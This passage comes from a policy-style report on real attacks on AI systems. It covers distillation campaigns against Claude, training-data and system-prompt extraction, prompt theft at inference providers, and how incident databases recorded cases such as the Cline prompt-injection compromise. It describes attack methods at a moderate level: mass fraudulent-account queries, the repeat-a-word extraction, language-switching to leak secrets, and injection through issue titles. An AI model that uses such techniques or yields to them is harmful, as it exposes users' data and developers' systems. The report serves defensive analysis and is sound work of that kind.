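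Four cases are too few to show how attackers behave in general, especially since both criminal cases became public because somebody was caught. A fraudster who uses many wigs may be easier to catch than one whose altered images look normal.

Attacks on language models are mostly consistent with the findings of Apruzzese and colleagues. The lawyers in Brazil used white text, the scam page aimed at an AI advertisement reviewer relied on known tricks, and at Datadog a malicious file name worked where prompt injection had failed. Language models accept instructions in ordinary words, so attackers need calculation even less than they do against image classifiers.

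Recent papers agree, but they are not independent confirmation because they cite Apruzzese and colleagues. Pustozerova and colleagues, who cite them among others, wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet used attacks optimised against a particular model on a large scale. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, cites the same work when it says that no gradient attack is known. It also gives a practical reason. An intruder normally cannot see the detector's gradients or query it freely, and may be unable to change one feature at will because the features constrain one another.

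An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who repeatedly makes random changes to a file and keeps the best version. Its working assumption is that this attacker would follow much the same strategy as one with gradients, though the search may take more tries. If so, "real attackers don't compute gradients" could be true even as automated searches become common. The stronger claim, that attackers don't need to optimise at all, depends on cost. Gal's automated rewording of paper abstracts was cheap enough that a fraudster might be tempted to use a similar method if it worked on a bank's checks.

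*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published attacks, mostly from ATLAS, and looks for the cheapest way to reduce each risk. In three of the four cases here, a good remedy lies outside the model: protecting the phone's camera, checking the licence with the state that issued it, and keeping the filter's scores out of the email. Cylance is the exception, because its detector needs better scoring if it treats a file as safer for containing text from a game.

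## Copying Claude and other models through mass queries

Silent Break's researchers copied Proofpoint's email filter to learn how to fool it, but a rival AI company may copy a model to get the model's abilities for its own products. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the laboratories could not have signed up openly.

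### The three campaigns

MiniMax accounted for most of the traffic. The shares below are calculated from Anthropic's minimum figures.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share | Abilities targeted | Main grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
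| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request metadata matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit MiniMax's public product plans |

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions, which it based partly on internet addresses and metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns.

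Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When the company released a new model, the accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. The metadata is stronger evidence than this switch, which is weak by itself because many honest customers also move to a new model on its first day.

### Why limits on single accounts fail

The 16 million exchanges went through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Over a month, that would be about 22 a day, which is normal for a programmer. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but the daily average would be lower over a longer period. A usage cap strict enough to stop such an account would also stop many paying customers, and the laboratory could avoid it by using more accounts.

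Usage varied widely around this average. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so even with 999 it would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges per account. A cap might have caught some of these accounts, but Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation.

The laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell American models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with other customers' unrelated requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

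Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. One of its examples is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. A single prompt like this would not be suspicious, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Repetition alone does not prove copying, because an ordinary business application may also send the same template for every customer. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing help distinguish copying from ordinary use.

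A laboratory can also divide its queries among several American companies, so no single company sees the whole campaign. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report that the companies share little information because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange.

### How answers become training data

To distil a model, a developer prepares many prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, discards the bad answers and keeps the rest with their prompts. It then trains its own model, the student, on these pairs. Each training step adjusts the student's parameters to make it slightly more likely to produce the teacher's answer. With enough examples, the student also does better on similar prompts that were not in the set.

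In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it, which produces worked examples for the student model to imitate. In others, DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a rubric. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where the student tries many answers and training favours those with high scores. This lets the student learn from Claude's judgement without seeing any answers Claude wrote.

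Even a few thousand answers can be useful for training another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, though far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, are about 30 times the number of o1 answers in that project.

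Even all 16 million exchanges could not have replaced pretraining, the main stage of training. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, while developers pretrain large models on trillions. But 32 billion tokens would be a very large dataset for the later stages, when developers teach a model particular skills.

The laboratories never obtained Claude's weights (its parameters), design or training data. A model trained on another model's answers learns little about subjects the queries did not cover. Reuters says distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

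Anthropic warns that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with biological weapons. Whether they do depends largely on the copy's developer, which can include refusals in the training data or leave them out.

### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI made a similar accusation to the US House Select Committee on China in February 2026. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes its claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs "in programmatic ways" and got around OpenAI's access restrictions with third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

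Google's threat intelligence group reported that extraction attempts against Gemini had increased over the previous year. One attempt involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic attributed more than that to DeepSeek alone.

OpenAI's account supports Anthropic's to some extent, since the two companies have separate records and both named DeepSeek. But both also compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used its announcement to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

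### From NSTM-4 to the November chip rule

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of government departments and agencies on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Michael Kratsios, the office's director, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. He promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The memo imposed no penalties, and Lawfare doubted that it would frighten China's laboratories.

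In distillation, the model's owner sends answers to the account that submitted the queries, so no break-in is needed. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) nevertheless described the memo as being about foreigners "cracking into" American networks.

Congress was considering penalties at the same time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) on 22 April, a week after its introduction. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies and proxy services involved, and would create a public list of them. Officials would then have to consider putting them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The president could also freeze their assets. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments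 about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

A later presidential memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, directed defence officials to work with willing companies on protecting models from copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the copying of models with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. That month Kratsios also accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

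The most detailed government accusation came in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the original three laboratories. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "critical core" of their model development. They also described an unusual use of prompt injection, in which MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product.

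The agencies advised American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole enterprise. They also suggested subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. If a company flagged an honest customer by mistake, that customer would get worse answers without being told. The agencies say some laboratories already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so an honest customer might be less likely than a distiller to notice the change.

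In October members of both parties proposed a bill that would have NIST write guidance on distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). The April bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen urged the government to pass it and to put the laboratories involved on the Entity List, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Z.AI had been on that list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, not for distillation.

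The strongest new measure is a Commerce Department rule that, since 19 November, has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule does not punish distillation, but it affects some of the same companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported a week after the rule took effect that Z.AI had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

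### Attack or breach of contract

Little has been documented about the accused laboratories' side. Z.AI did not immediately respond to The Business Times, and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about its researchers' use of OpenAI's models. Chinese officials replied to the complaint in Chengdu. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific promises.

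Reuters says that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, but breaking this rule is a breach of contract, which is not necessarily a crime. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says the government accused the companies of distilling "illegally", but the agencies' summary refers to violations of terms of use.

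American prosecutors could try other laws. Just Security considers computer-fraud charges more suitable than trade-secret charges, because the laboratories used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions and it is unclear whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. It also mentions a policy researcher's proposal that Congress make it a crime to distil a model in breach of its terms. The proposal suggests that existing law may not clearly cover the practice.

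Critics also point out that American laboratories trained their own models on text from people who never agreed to it. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for this. This criticism weakens the companies' claim to own what their models produce, but it does not excuse false accounts. A customer who signed up under its own name and trained a model on the answers would only have broken a contract, whereas the customers Anthropic describes hid their identities, evaded a regional ban and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them.

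On Anthropic's evidence, this was a realised attack because the account holders got the answers they wanted. It is far less certain how much those answers improved the laboratories' models. Whether the law requires distillation to be reported is a separate question.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt, but not the actual prompts, internet addresses or account records, so nobody outside the company and its partners can repeat the attribution. This limitation matters because Anthropic had to separate a laboratory's prompts from those of a proxy service's other customers, and it has not explained how.

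Reuters found some independent evidence in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, many of which describe training Chinese models on American models' answers. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found the same practice in more than 80 papers and patents from military researchers and others. These documents show that the practice is common and that its users often discuss it openly, but they do not confirm the fraudulent accounts or Anthropic's totals.

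The government has also kept most of its evidence hidden, and parts of the September advisory look careless. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions, but the dates still do not fit. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt.

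The Kimi K3 accusation met similar doubts. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, about six weeks before Kratsios spoke, so its answers could probably have shaped only the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

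The claim that the laboratories depend on distillation is the hardest to check. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company may put a lot of effort into something that helps only a little. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. Z.AI's delay is some evidence that distillation matters, but the report of the delay relies on one anonymous source.

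A developer could gather better evidence of copying by planting a marker, as ICML did with its hidden phrases. It could give suspected accounts answers containing a harmless but very unusual pattern, record the pattern in advance with a neutral party, and look for it in the rival's next model. Outsiders could then run the test themselves. The rival's model might not learn the pattern, or the rival might filter it out, so failing to find it would be only weak evidence that no copying took place.

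### Recovering training data and hidden instructions

Distillers want a model's skills. Other extraction attacks recover specific text, and they can need far fewer queries.

In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data word for word. They asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a while it produced other text instead, some of which matched pages in a large collection of web data the researchers had assembled. The recovered text included people's contact details. The researchers carried out the attack as a demonstration and told OpenAI about it before publishing.

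ChatGPT later began to refuse such requests, and OpenAI has since replaced the model they tested. But blocking one kind of request does not remove the memorised text from a model, and extraction remained possible by other methods. In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported extracting nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after jailbreaking it.

Hidden instructions are easier to extract, because they are in the model's input during every conversation. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to persuade the models to reveal the code, and succeeded with 296 (82%). Of the other 67, the researchers had discarded 17 and listed 50 as pending, so the true share could be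 higher.

More than half of the successful attempts switched to a language other than English, most often French. A model failed if it disclosed the code even once, so the result does not show how often each model would leak it. The code was also meaningless, and a model might be less likely to reveal something that looked like a real password.

Serpa and colleagues also point to public collections of system prompts that outsiders have extracted from more than 30 commercial AI products. Where the prompts are genuine, these attacks were actually carried out, though a leaked prompt may do little harm if it contains only instructions about tone. They advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important rules with ordinary software.

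### Prompts stolen from hosting firms

In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported thefts of the text that customers send to models. Between July and November, Dragos had sent about two million prompts to inference providers, which run models on their own computers for many other companies. Each prompt contained its own web link and fake login credentials, including keys to an empty Amazon cloud account, so anyone who used a key could have learned it only from that prompt.

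Intruders stole data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, a thief took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and tested some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so the thief must have been copying traffic as it arrived.

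This was an ordinary break-in that did not require manipulating a model or its answers, and the intruder could have robbed any other web service in the same way. The thefts exposed whatever customers had typed, possibly including passwords and private documents, whereas distillation harms the model's owner by narrowing its lead over competitors. Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with Dragos's own.

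Some of the stolen requests had a "zero data retention" setting, under which a provider is not supposed to store prompts. This setting does not stop someone from copying a prompt when it arrives.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) said that it had removed three providers and notified customers who might be affected. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, which are individual models at individual providers, some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and they may not be the three that Dragos found breached.

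Dragos also found prompts leaking without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers who offered models at the lowest prices recorded the prompts they received. A Chinese laboratory that Dragos did not name opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained.

*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that MiniMax replied to OpenRouter's notice on 24 November. MiniMax said its security monitoring had saved links from some forwarded requests and automatically visited some of those links. It said it had switched this off on the routes it identified, deleted the saved links, and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked.

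## How public databases record these attacks

Public databases cannot include attacks that nobody has noticed. Three hosting companies did not know that intruders were copying their customers' prompts until Dragos told them. Databases may also leave out well-documented attacks, because each database collects a different kind of event.

| Database or scheme | Who supplies the cases | What qualifies | Who decides |
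|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone can propose one | A real attack or a researchers' exercise involving AI | MITRE |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit one | An attack or accident involving an AI system in use | MITRE, which shows the data only to members |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit one | An alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | The database's editors |
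| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | News articles | Harm, or a plausible risk of it | An AI-generated classification |
| CVE list | Software companies and other authorised bodies | A flaw in a product | The body that assigns the number |

### Incidents and exercises in ATLAS

The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue breaks each case study into steps and links each step to a known technique. It also lists each case's date, actor, target and type, either "incident" or "exercise". It has no separate fields for the number of victims, the money lost or the evidence that the attack worked, so readers have to look for those in the description.

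Judging by the entries' creation dates, the catalogue had 42 case studies in November 2025, 52 in early February 2026 and 68 by the end of July. Of these, 50 are exercises and 18 are incidents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains part of the growth. MITRE made it easier for outsiders to propose cases, switched to monthly releases and added more than 20 case studies with help from 16 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

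Security companies often contribute their own research, as Trend Micro did with its study of container registries. This may be one reason exercises outnumber incidents. A company can publish a demonstration whenever it likes, while the victim of a real attack has little to gain from describing it.

The 18 incidents are a mixed group, and fewer than half are realised attacks on an AI system through its inputs, data or outputs.

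| What happened | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Realised attack on an AI system | 6 | Tay, the Shanghai and California frauds, the copying of Claude, mutated ransomware samples on VirusTotal, a group that bypassed the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service |
| Attempt, or no known victim | 4 | Amazon Q, phishing pages with altered logos, malware containing a prompt injection, a deepfake tool on sale to fraudsters |
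| Ordinary break-in or malware | 6 | Clearview AI, PyTorch, Ray computing clusters, stolen cloud credentials, infected model files on Hugging Face, a fake Postmark email tool |
| AI as the attacker's tool | 2 | The malware programs SesameOp and LAMEHUG |

Some of these cases are borderline. Somebody uploaded many mutated copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a website where security companies share suspicious files. Several companies began classifying the copies as ransomware although most would not run, which was a fairly harmless change in behaviour. The phishing pages fooled the part of a detector that recognises brand logos, but other parts caught them, so the attack as a whole failed.

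None of the six realised attacks used indirect prompt injection. Two of the attempts relied on a planted prompt, and neither worked. The prompt in the Amazon case contained a syntax error, and the security company Check Point found that the one in the malware had no effect on the models it tested. Prompt injection is far more common among the exercises, appearing in about half of the 50.

ATLAS does not always label cases consistently. It calls the Clearview AI case an incident, although the only known intruders were security researchers who found that anyone could register for the company's private code store. It calls another case an exercise, although 16 people who had not agreed to take part ran a researcher's booby-trapped add-on for the AI agent OpenClaw on their computers within eight hours of its publication. The code only contacted the researcher's server and warned the users of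 the danger.

Mistakes can also remain after an entry is edited. The Cylance entry dates the attack to 7 September 2019, seven weeks after Skylight published its findings. Somebody may have swapped the day and the month, since 9 July would fit the week of work that Skylight described. MITRE edited this entry and the one on the Shanghai fraud on 31 March 2026, but left the date in the first and the misleading $77 million figure in the second.

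Some sources also attribute much larger totals to ATLAS. In a March 2026 review, Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset". The 500 cannot be ATLAS case studies, because ATLAS had only 68 of those four months later.

### Sharing without publishing

MITRE (2024) launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 with more than 15 companies, on the principle that victims may be more willing to report an attack if the public never sees their name. Anyone can report an attack or accident through a website, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership. Members receive anonymised data about other organisations' cases. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Announces AI Incident Sharing Project*, the scheme uses STIX, a standard format that lets security programs exchange information about threats automatically.

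The scheme is anonymous and MITRE's announcement does not provide for a public list, so people outside the scheme cannot count the cases, check them or find out whether Cline is among them.

In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems. It describes what companies can usefully tell CISA and its partners, and how those partners may pass the information on. Because the playbook is a procedure rather than a database, it produces no public record of cases.

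### Databases that sort by harm

The AI Incident Database is much larger than ATLAS. In March 2026 it had 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, according to a count that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. Most were not attacks. For example, the database includes a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest that followed a face recognition error.

Nearly every entry gives a title, a description and a date, and identifies the system, the organisation that deployed it and the people harmed. Classifying whether the harm was intended is optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in optional classifications inconsistently. A researcher therefore cannot count attacks reliably by filtering the database, and would have to read the entries.

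The OECD's monitor collects news articles about an event and adds an AI-generated summary and classification. It labels an event an "incident" if harm occurred and a "hazard" if harm was only plausible. The OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* classifies Matthew Elliott's hidden instructions as a hazard, because the court used no AI and nobody was harmed.

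That result is sensible, but "hazard" can cover both a failed attack by a litigant and a flaw that only researchers have exploited. The OECD also warns readers not to treat the entries as its official view.

### What gets a CVE number

MITRE runs the CVE list on CISA's behalf, but many software companies assign CVE numbers for their own products. A company that does not consider something a flaw may therefore leave it without a number.

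In one example from ATLAS, researchers at Lumia Security showed that someone with access to a computer could take login tokens from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot desktop apps, then read or alter the owner's conversations. Microsoft replied that the attack did not cross a security boundary that would justify a CVE. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the researchers' reports as informational. The companies have a reasonable argument, because an attacker who can read a computer's memory can already do a lot of damage.

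A disputed CVE number can be almost as unhelpful to defenders as no number. Ray, a program for running AI work on many machines at once, accepts commands without a password. Its developer, Anyscale, says this is a design decision because Ray belongs on a private network. The flaw's CVE number is marked as disputed, so many scanning tools do not show it. When the security company Oligo noticed attackers taking over exposed Ray machines, the attacks had been going on for at least seven months.

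CVE numbers are also a poor guide to which attacks did harm. EchoLeak has a number but no known victims. The altered release of Amazon Q also has one, CVE-2025-8217, although the planted code never ran. The altered release of Cline has none, although it installed an unwanted program on people's computers. The two releases were similar enough that the difference is probably due to the companies' choices.

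The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records flaws in AI systems specifically, but it has received few contributions. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. One of the 2025 reports describes a bias that involved no attacker, in which a model judged the sentence "This film was filmed in" more or less favourably depending on the country named.

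### The Cline compromise in six databases

The Cline case is a good test of these databases because its main events are unusually well documented. An attacker very probably used a prompt injection to steal a publishing token, then released a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. The account of the case differs from one record to the next.

Most software tools would have used GitHub's advisory to warn Cline's users. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, includes the advisory's text in *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). OSV also lists the same release as a malicious package in *MAL-2026-1380* (2026). The security company Snyk keeps its own record, *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026).

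| Record | Cause given | Severity or harm | Missing or contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, no. 1680 | Prompt injection and a poisoned cache, "reportedly" | Harm to Cline, its users and software developers | Lists "threat actors" among those who deployed the AI system |
| GitHub advisory | A compromised npm token | Low | Does not mention an AI agent or prompt injection |
| OSV's malicious-package entry | A compromised npm token | Malicious code | Quotes Cline's statement that OpenClaw is not malicious |
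| Snyk | A compromised npm token | Critical, with the status "attacked" | Gives a disclosure date one day before the release |
| CVE list | No entry | | |
| ATLAS, July 2026 | No entry | | Includes a later demonstration of a similar flaw |

The advisory's severity rating is "low" and Snyk's is "critical". Both are defensible, because the attack did little damage but gave an outsider the ability to run any command on the computer of anyone who installed the update. Snyk's rating makes more sense for a company deciding how urgently to remove the package, and the advisory's rating makes more sense for a company assessing what happened to its computers.

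The same difference explains why one OSV entry can classify the release as malicious while quoting a statement that OpenClaw is not malicious. An intruder had still added the command that installed OpenClaw, and a security tool should flag that change.

The missing cause matters more for anyone studying attacks on AI. GitHub published the advisory on 19 February, ten days after Khan publicly explained how an issue title could lead to a malicious release. Yet the advisory begins with the compromised token and does not explain how the intruder might have obtained it. Its weakness type field is empty. A researcher who searched GitHub's advisories for "prompt injection" would miss the best-documented case of a criminal using prompt injection.

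The advisory could have included the first step and described it as suspected, as the AI Incident Database did. There is an argument for leaving it out, since the step was unproved and an advisory's main purpose is to tell users which version is dangerous and how to remove it, which this one does well.

That entry is the most informative of the six for this purpose. Its named editor, Daniel Atherton, linked five sources: Khan's disclosure, two accounts by security companies, Cline's post-mortem and the GitHub advisory. All five come from companies or researchers with a direct interest in the case, so they are weaker confirmation than five independent sources would be.

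The entry's format also suits accidents better than attacks. It has main fields for the AI system's developer, its deployer and those it harmed, but no separate field for an attacker, so the entry lists the intruder alongside Cline as a deployer. The automatic list of similar incidents doesn't help a security team either, because it includes a copyright dispute over GitHub Copilot, biased pictures from DALL-E Mini and climate misinformation on YouTube.

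The most surprising gap in ATLAS is the attack on Cline. The July edition includes a demonstration by Microsoft researchers, who used text on GitHub to make Anthropic's Claude Code tool reveal a secret key in a test project. Microsoft published that work in June 2026, four months after somebody had apparently used a closely related method on Cline. Anyone who relied on the July edition would conclude that only researchers had attacked an AI agent this way.

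Under the OECD's rule, the compromise would be an incident only if installing an unwanted program counts as harm. Otherwise, it would be a hazard, as are Elliott's jokes and hidden instructions.

### OWASP's incident counts

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, also compiles lists of AI incidents. Only one of the eight major incidents in its round-up for 1 January to 11 April 2026 had a CVE number.

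Seven of the eight cases on OWASP's list have no CVE number, but that proportion may not hold for attacks on AI systems in general, because OWASP selects its cases without trying to be exhaustive and eight is a small sample. Some of the cases also involved no AI flaw that could have been given a number. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the list includes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to find and exploit weaknesses in the agencies' own systems. Still, a company that watches only for new CVE numbers would miss most of the events that OWASP considered important.

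OWASP also publishes a list of the ten biggest risks for applications built on language models. Security practitioners put prompt injection first in the edition of 4 August 2026, as they had in the two earlier editions. But *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks only by the number of recorded incidents.

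OWASP says that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and concludes that the public count understates the risk. A low count may be the result of effective defences, so it would not justify removing them.

### Whether successful attacks are rare

Another possible explanation is that prompt injection seldom succeeds against real targets and practitioners overrate it. OWASP's explanation, that defenders stop most attacks, would also mean that successful attacks are rare. The two explanations differ on why they are rare and whether they would stay rare if companies spent less on defence.

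Good defences cannot fully explain why the public record contains so few attacks like the one on Cline. Researchers keep breaking into products from companies that take the problem seriously, including Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Cline had weak defences and made a common mistake, so there should be more cases like it on record if criminals had been trying hard.

Studies cited by Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that criminals may prefer phishing and stolen passwords to prompt injection. If that is why successful injections are rare, they could quickly become more common, because each new agent with access to money or private data gives criminals more reason to learn the method.

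Prompt injection incidents are also more likely than most to be missing from the record. Data theft through a flaw like EchoLeak could look like normal use, whereas anyone can see a chatbot's false answer and send it to a journalist. Coker reports that misinformation ranks among the top risks by number of incidents, which is consistent with this difference in visibility.

Classification could lower the count further if each incident goes into only one category. Prompt injection is a method, while several of the other risks on OWASP's list describe a result or a design weakness. A successful EchoLeak attack could be counted instead as "sensitive information disclosure", which OWASP ranks second. The Cline incident could be counted as "excessive agency", ranked third, because the agent had powers it did not need for sorting bug reports.

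OWASP (2026) says the list draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", but ATLAS had only 18 incidents in July and the AI Incident Database had 1,366 of every kind in March. It is unclear what OWASP counted, but its total probably includes many ordinary failures, such as invented facts, that involved no attacker. Prompt injection would rank low in such a collection even if it were the most common deliberate attack.

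Published lists of attacks can make criminal attacks seem more common than they are. In January 2026, Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi identified 21 attacks on language-model systems that passed through several stages, as a conventional malware campaign does. Their list is good evidence that a prompt injection can start a longer intrusion, but it is not a count of criminal attacks, because it includes research studies as well as real incidents.

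The alternative is therefore partly right. Confirmed successes are rare, and neither OWASP's ranking nor the number of demonstrations is evidence that they are common. But practitioners can still reasonably rank prompt injection first, because they are judging what an attacker could do to their systems in the future, while incident counts mostly measure past attacks that someone noticed and reported.

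## What the law requires to be reported, and what a report should contain

Companies can usually choose whether to report an attack to a public database, but several laws now require them to report certain events. Some of these laws apply when an AI system has caused serious harm, and others when an attacker has compromised a product or a network. Few of the known attacks on AI systems caused serious harm, so laws of the first kind do not cover most of them.

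These laws are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

| Duty | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm caused by a high-risk AI system | The system's provider, to a national market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies from 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
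| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | Applies from 2 August 2025; the code is voluntary |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | The manufacturer, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | Applies from 11 September 2026 |
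| US CIRCIA rule | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | Critical infrastructure organisations, to CISA | 72 hours; 24 after a ransom payment | Not yet in force |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
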